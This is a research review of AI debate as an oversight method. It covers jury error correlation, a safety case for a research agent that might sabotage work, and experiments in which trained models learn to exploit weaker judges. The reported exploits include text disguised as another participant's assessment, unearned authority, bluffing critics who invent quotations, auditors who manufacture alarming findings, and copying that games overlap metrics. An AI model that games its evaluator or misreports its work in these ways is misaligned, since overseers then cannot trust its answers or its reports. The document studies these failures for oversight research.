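Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the danger of a debater exploiting the judge's biases. If three people read a list of handwritten numbers and each misreads a different one, the other two outvote each mistake. But if all three learned to write a 1 as a single plain stroke, they might all mistake a 1 with a long upstroke for a 7, and adding more readers who were taught the same way would not help.

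*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of shared mistakes. If each of K judges errs with probability e, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, the variance of the panel's error is

(1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

Averaging the verdicts of nine independent judges, for whom r is 0, reduces the variance to one ninth of a single judge's. If r is 0.8, the variance only falls to 82% of a single judge's, and adding more judges can't bring it below 80%. In the study, the best models shared most of their mistakes. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

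A majority of even a diverse jury will be wrong about some questions. Suppose each of three jurors is systematically wrong about 3% of questions, and their errors overlap only by chance. At least two of them will be wrong about roughly 0.26% of questions. If questions arrived at random, this would be a great improvement over a single juror, but a debater who can steer the debate needs to reach only one question that the majority gets wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial for a jury to withstand the worst claim that an adversary can reach. The panel experiments described earlier assigned debaters to fixed statements and measured only average accuracy.

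How to design such a jury is an open question. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks whether it helps to weight raters by their confidence, pool their answers, let them discuss a question first or give them longer to think. A jury also costs more than a single judge, and keeping costs down was one reason for using a weak judge.

### Where a safety case depends on the judge

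A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. In the sketch, debate training keeps the agent honest, and training continues while the agent works.

Much of the argument depends on comparing debate with M, the long computation that defines the right answer in the theory of debate. Here M would follow every possible argument and counterargument, with a simulated human judge at the end of each line of argument. If debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers are mostly true, then the agent's answers will be mostly true.

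Whether M's answers are true depends partly on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic error, such as claims that exploit people's biases or emotions. They need limits both on how far human judgement departs from the truth and on how far the simulated judge departs from human judgement.

Trial debates could provide evidence for the first limit. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but people who judge mathematical claims well may still judge research plans badly. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers can check for familiar biases but may overlook unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how small the error would need to be. The second limit could fail if the model that simulates the judge deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

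Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. To make it easier, they leave out questions that involve value judgements, arguing that people are less prone to moral and emotional bias about technical research. They also assume that the agent could be dishonest only when the judge would miss it, and that each such error would do as much harm as possible. The setting must therefore be one where a few errors cannot cause a disaster. But if people misjudge a whole class of research questions, there may be more than a few errors.

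### Letting the opponent overturn some answers

Buhl and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. This power needs a limit, since a losing debater would otherwise block everything.

A proposed protocol sets the limit by assuming that H, the human oracle, is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions. Nobody needs to know which ones. (The safety case also uses the letter ε, but there it stands for the AI system's own error rate.) Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it:

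1. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule that picks out the questions on which he rejects H's answer.
2. The designers apply the rule to a random sample of questions and check that it picks out no more than a fraction ε of them.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual. If they reach a question that the rule picks out, Bob may replace H's answer with any answer he likes. H decides the rest.

Bob can now win the dispute about the handwritten list. His rule picks out entry 312, which is about 0.1% of the list, and he replaces 147 with 141.

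The protection comes at a price, because a dishonest Bob can overturn correct answers too. With ε at 1%, he can change ten of the 1,024 entries. An honest Alice therefore can't defend an exact total of 50,000, which a change to any entry would upset. If no entry can exceed 200, though, Bob can take at most 2,000 off the total, and she can still defend the claim that it is above 45,000. (This assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in adding.)

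In general, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of H's answers. A false claim that depends on H's actual mistakes fails this test, because Bob can correct them all. The requirement resembles stability in prover-estimator debate, since both rule out arguments that a few small errors could overturn.

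It is less clear what debaters with limited computing power could achieve. Bob's rule is too large to write out, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of Bob. Anyone can ask the copy whether it rejects a given question, and resetting it after each answer keeps it from adapting. But the copy would have to predict, before the debate begins, which answers will matter.

### One per cent of which questions

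The claim that H is wrong about at most 1% of questions depends on how often each kind of question comes up, which the protocol as described does not specify. The two obvious choices are the questions that people ordinarily answer and the questions that trained debaters put to H, and these can be very different.

Suppose that every question the debaters put to H is about whether we can learn anything about one AI system from an experiment on another, and that such questions make up 0.5% of the ones people ordinarily answer, or 500 out of every 100,000.

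If ε is 1% of ordinary questions, H may be wrong about 1,000 of them, which could include all 500 questions of the kind that the debaters ask. Without Bob's new power, a dishonest Alice could then win every time, even though H is right about at least 99% of ordinary questions. With that power, Bob can overturn all 500 answers. Alice can then never win, even when she is right, so the protocol is safe but useless for these questions.

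If ε is instead 1% of the questions that the debaters ask, Bob can overturn only five of the 500 answers, and many of Alice's sound arguments may survive. But the protocol then protects against H's errors only if H is right about at least 495 of the 500 questions, and a good record on ordinary questions is no evidence of that. Under the earlier reading of ε, the same 1% allows H to be wrong about all 500.

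The same choice arises in the safety case. Buhl and colleagues assume that human input is reliable enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries", and the relevant queries are the ones that decide debates. Designers can identify these by recording the debates of trained systems, but they may have no comparable record of the questions people ordinarily answer.

The debaters' questions can also change during training. If Alice wins more often when a debate ends on a question that H gets wrong, training will make such questions more common, and H's error rate will rise without any change in H. Designers would have to keep measuring that rate on recent debates. Where they don't know the right answers, they could give a sample of the questions to teams of experts with more time and compare their answers with H's. This would reveal the mistakes that time and expertise can correct,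 but not the biases that the experts share with H.

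## What training to win teaches the debaters

Training on verdicts rewards debaters for exploiting the judge's mistakes, and several research groups have measured whether they learn to do so. Most of the experiments use questions whose answers the researchers know but keep from the judge. The researchers reward a model when the judge approves of its work, and separately check how often the model is right. If approval and accuracy rise together, the model is probably learning to answer better, but if only approval rises, it is learning to exploit the judge.

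### Approval without an opponent

In an early experiment with no opposing debater, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). The reward came from automatic substitutes for human raters: a model of people's judgements for the stories, and the two easiest tests for the programs. People then evaluated outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

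After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of its answers and 14 points more of its programs, although these were hardly more likely to be correct. People also missed more errors. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65% afterwards.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll trace much of this result to faults in the set-up. The software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never saw the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. With full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and shortened stories,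 accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so the missing text does not explain the whole difference.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for approval can encourage models to mislead people, but their corrections make the original figures weak evidence of how much ordinary training does this. The faulty set-up is still relevant to debate, because a debate judge often cannot tell which answers are true.

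### Debaters trained on hidden stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to debate copies of itself about stories that the judge had not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate.

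As the debaters became better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. A consultant trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. The debaters' win rates before this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates before another model, compared with only 0.51 for the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters had learned to be informative, while the consultant had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

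However, the debaters' replies to each other contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% when it read two consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's. It also did as well with one-turn debates, in which debaters can't reply to each other. The judge mainly benefited from seeing the evidence for both answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether lies are easier to refute than to tell.

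### A critic before a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training runs in which everyone saw the same competition-style mathematics problems, with no hidden texts. Working alone, the judge solved 67% of the problems kept back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge. Training never changed the judge, so it could not learn to resist a tactic that had fooled it before.

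They compared three ways of training Alice, the debater who solves the problem:

- **Alice alone.** The judge reads her solution and decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Alice and a critic.** Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides, and receives whatever share of the votes Alice does not. One model plays both roles.
- **True answers.** A program compares Alice's final answer with the known one. This gives a rough idea of what training could achieve with a perfect judge.

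| Training | Peak accuracy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while her reward kept rising |
| Alice and a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. Peak accuracy rose by only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy not falling afterwards. They could find the peak because they knew the answers. If the answers were unknown, nobody would know when to stop training, and without the critic, Alice would have kept getting worse.

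The researchers measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose Alice submits 100 solutions, 70 of them right, and the judge approves 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a correlation of 0.52. After more training, 70 are still right, but the judge now approves 69 of those and 27 of the wrong ones. Alice's approval rate has risen from 70% to 96%, while the correlation has fallen to 0.20. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily when Alice trained alone and held up for much longer with a critic.

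Some of that advantage may come from slower training rather than from Bob's arguments. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs for stability, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so Alice may have taken longer to discover the judge's weaknesses. They also did only three runs without a critic, four with one and one on true answers.

### What Alice and Bob learned

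When Alice trained alone, she learned to present her solutions as if somebody had already checked them, write with unearned authority, and declare problems flawed. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text disguised as another participant's assessment. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These tactics largely disappeared when Alice faced a critic, although she still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out the steps she had skipped, which is what a critic should do, but he also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did.

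The debaters' instructions made little difference to how they behaved after training. One prompt told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both, because he earned his reward only when the judge rejected her answer. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but the reward overrode this instruction during training, and her peak accuracy was about the same as that of an Alice without it.

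In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say they would keep only Alice's first solution once training is over. They compare Bob to a defence attorney and accept that he may lie, as long as his attacks improve Alice's solutions. That may be acceptable in training, but anyone who read the debate for advice would be exposed to Bob's lies.

The results also depended heavily on the judge's ability to check an argument. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge pay attention to the mathematics again, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge, but her replies became emphatic and accusatory. With the normal judge, adding a reply brought no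 benefit.

This fits the results of Elasky and colleagues, whose untrained critics helped only the judges that checked the critics' claims. A judge limited to fifty words, with no private reasoning, can check very little.

It is also hard to learn to persuade this judge of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob rewards based on the known answers while Alice stayed fixed. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved slowly when the reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

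Having Alice write solutions that looked easier to check did not stop her from exploiting the judge either. When the researchers had her write short numbered steps without a critic, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the ordinary runs. They speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

### Why the critic had a word limit

In preliminary runs, Bob could write as much as he liked. His critiques grew longer, the judge favoured length, and Bob won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but they did not limit the length of Alice's solution. They conclude that exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

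Bob has an advantage because he speaks after Alice. He can fit his attack to her solution, while she has to prepare for any attack he might make. The word limit offsets this advantage but also makes honest criticism harder. If Alice uses a theorem that fails when a certain number is zero, Bob has to state the condition, show that the number can be zero and explain how this changes the answer. If he has room only to say that the theorem does not apply, the judge has to take his word for it. Human debaters in the 2019 experiments had similar trouble with their 250-character limit.

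A word limit also addresses only one bias. At 150 words, Bob already wrote more aggressively and with more visual emphasis, and occasionally dominated the debates, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. A restriction may also encourage another exploit. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from documents, using simple measures of text overlap in place of a judge's criteria. Adding a penalty for bad formatting, a common remedy for such exploits, raised the rate of word-for-word copying from 27% to 99%.

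The copying made the answers worse. On questions about medical research, models trained this way stated the right answer only 21% of the time, down from 51% before training, although a judge of faithfulness to the documents would have rated the copied text highly. Nagori did not study debate, but the result shows why designers need to check how their debaters behave after every change to the rules.

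### Better answers and worse objections

A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a similar design but a less encouraging outcome. A proposer solved mathematics problems, a critic attacked the solutions, and a weaker model judged them. The proposer's accuracy rose over training, but the critic learned to make harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree at first and then condemn the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

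A judge that is getting worse can still train a better proposer, possibly because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than average. Suppose the critic makes the judge so cautious that it approves only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution is still four times as likely to earn a reward, so training favours it. A judge without a critic might approve 98% of right solutions and 96% of wrong ones. This judge wrongly rejects fewer solutions, but it gives the proposer almost no incentive to be right.

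Elasky and colleagues also note that approving a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But training can tolerate only so much unfair rejection. If the critic can get every solution rejected, the reward no longer depends on whether the solution is right. That may be what happened when Bob had no word limit.

Several differences could explain why the two experiments had different results. Kenton and colleagues stress that the model in the concurrent experiment could already solve most of its problems before training, and they think this is why its researchers had to handicap it by shortening its reasoning. The word limit in Kenton and colleagues' own experiment may matter as much. In both experiments, the critic received no reward for admitting that a solution was correct.

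One remedy is to train critics partly on cases where there is nothing to find. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors, which are models that search other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions they had not established. Having the judge compare two investigations was more reliable, but the researchers also had to include harmless models in training to keep false alarms rare.

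Comparisons had the opposite effect for Kenton and colleagues. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster when it chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed one at a time. The tasks are too different to say why. Kenton and colleagues also tried letting debates end in a draw, so that Bob might not have needed to attack correct solutions, but this worked no better than having no critic.

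### Does the critic need training too?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested how much the critic's own improvement contributes, without training any models. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and had a weaker model score the results as the judge. They then imitated training by choosing the speeches that the judge scored highest for the speaker's side.

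In this method, called best-of-n, one draws n speeches from the pool with replacement and keeps the best. If there are 50 speeches, the chance of ending up with the one ranked r-th from the bottom is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

The top speech, for which r is 50, has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n for one side therefore shows what happens when only that side gets better at winning.

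Without a critic, choosing solutions by their score lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming and formal mathematics. Adding a reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematics. Choosing better critiques and replies barely changed accuracy. An ordinary critic with suitable instructions did about as well as one selected for its success with the judge.

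This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found that critics that did not train alongside Alice were no better than having no critic. Part of the explanation may be that best-of-n can only choose among speeches a model already produces. In real training, Alice can gradually learn to get past a critic that never changes, and a tactic that works on one question can spread to others.

Some evidence suggests that tactics do carry over easily between questions. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their problems, training on true answers generalised much worse to new problems, while training on the judge's approval was affected less. They infer that a judge's weakness tends to be the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect exploits that carry over between questions. It also used few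 problems and judges that gave one-word answers, so it could have missed a small benefit from better critics.

### The judge's ability and the size of the gap

A judge may be easy to exploit because it is bad at the task or because the debaters are much more capable than it is. Improving the judge would bring lasting gains in the first case, but in the second, each new generation of debaters would undo them. Weakening the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, both makes it worse at the task and widens the gap between it and the debaters, so it cannot show which of the two makes a judge easy to exploit.

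Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics against judges of different sizes, without critics. Across the 12 combinations of model and judge, the judges approved more answers as training went on, but the models became hardly any more accurate, and in some combinations they became much less accurate. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% when it was trained against a judge with one billion parameters.

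Wang measured exploitation by taking the wrong answers a judge would have rejected at first and calculating the share it later accepted. For example, a judge with seven billion parameters accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start of training and 47% late in training. The judge had originally rejected 84%, so the exploitation rate was (0.47 − 0.16)/0.84, or about 37%.

This share was lower for judges that had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a correlation of −0.69). The judge's lead over the model predicted it less well. In one preplanned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a more able judge with a smaller lead. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, the fooled share ranged from 37% to 85% depending on the developer, so parameter count did not guarantee resistance.

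These results suggest that the judge's ability matters most, but Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The combinations are also a poor match for debate before a weaker judge, because only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did.

### When the judge sees the answer first

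Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, suggests that capable judges make such mistakes because a judge with nothing to compare an answer with tends to assess whether it looks correct. In the main experiment, a model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained on the ones it approved. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning.

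The wrong answers also fooled models that were not used in the training. A much larger model of the same family accepted 77% of them. A panel of three models from different developers, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55%. When Zhou used the panel's approval as the reward, the trained model learned to satisfy all three judges. This result is a practical example of how adding judges cannot remove the errors they share.

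The more often a model is wrong, the more room there is for such exploitation. A judge can overestimate a model's accuracy by at most the share of answers it gets wrong, which is 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Debate is therefore most exposed on questions at the limit of a system's ability, where people would most like to use it.

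When Zhou had the judge write down its own answer before assessing the one in front of it, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told only to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful. A judge that approves only answers matching its own can accept a wrong one only by independently making the same mistake. This judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, so its 7% error rate is an upper limit on how often it would accept a wrong answer.

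But that limit is useful only if the judge can solve the problem, and a judge who can has little need for a debate. On programming problems, writing down an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one easier to fool. It would also hurt the judge in the medical example, who would write down 95% and then reject Alice's correct answer. A judge that cannot find the answer alone needs another way to test whether a plausible argument is sound. A critic may provide one, but Zhou did not test debate.

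### What these experiments leave untested

No human judge decided the rewards in these experiments. The people in the study by Wen and colleagues evaluated outputs only before and after training, and the judge used by Arnesen and colleagues was a model trained on human verdicts. A person who judged throughout training might learn to recognise a repeated tactic, which a frozen model cannot do, but might also get tired or become ashamed to disagree with a confident speaker. Experiments with models cannot show which effect would be stronger.

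The gaps in ability were also modest. In the main experiment, the judge solved 67% of the problems and the trained debaters about 75%. The weakened judge was further behind, but because it lacked time to think, not because the concepts were unfamiliar. If debaters used mathematics that the judge had never encountered, Bob might be unable to explain a real error at any length.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns questions without checkable answers, such as whether a research plan is wise. Bob can point to a mathematical error, but he may have nothing so definite to point to in a dispute about judgement, so an unfair objection could be harder to tell from a fair one. For such questions, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as a substitute for the truth to measure whether the weaker judge is being exploited. Zhou's results are a reason for caution, since the stronger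 model may accept many of the same wrong answers as the weaker judge. Measured accuracy would then keep rising with the reward even though the judge was being exploited.
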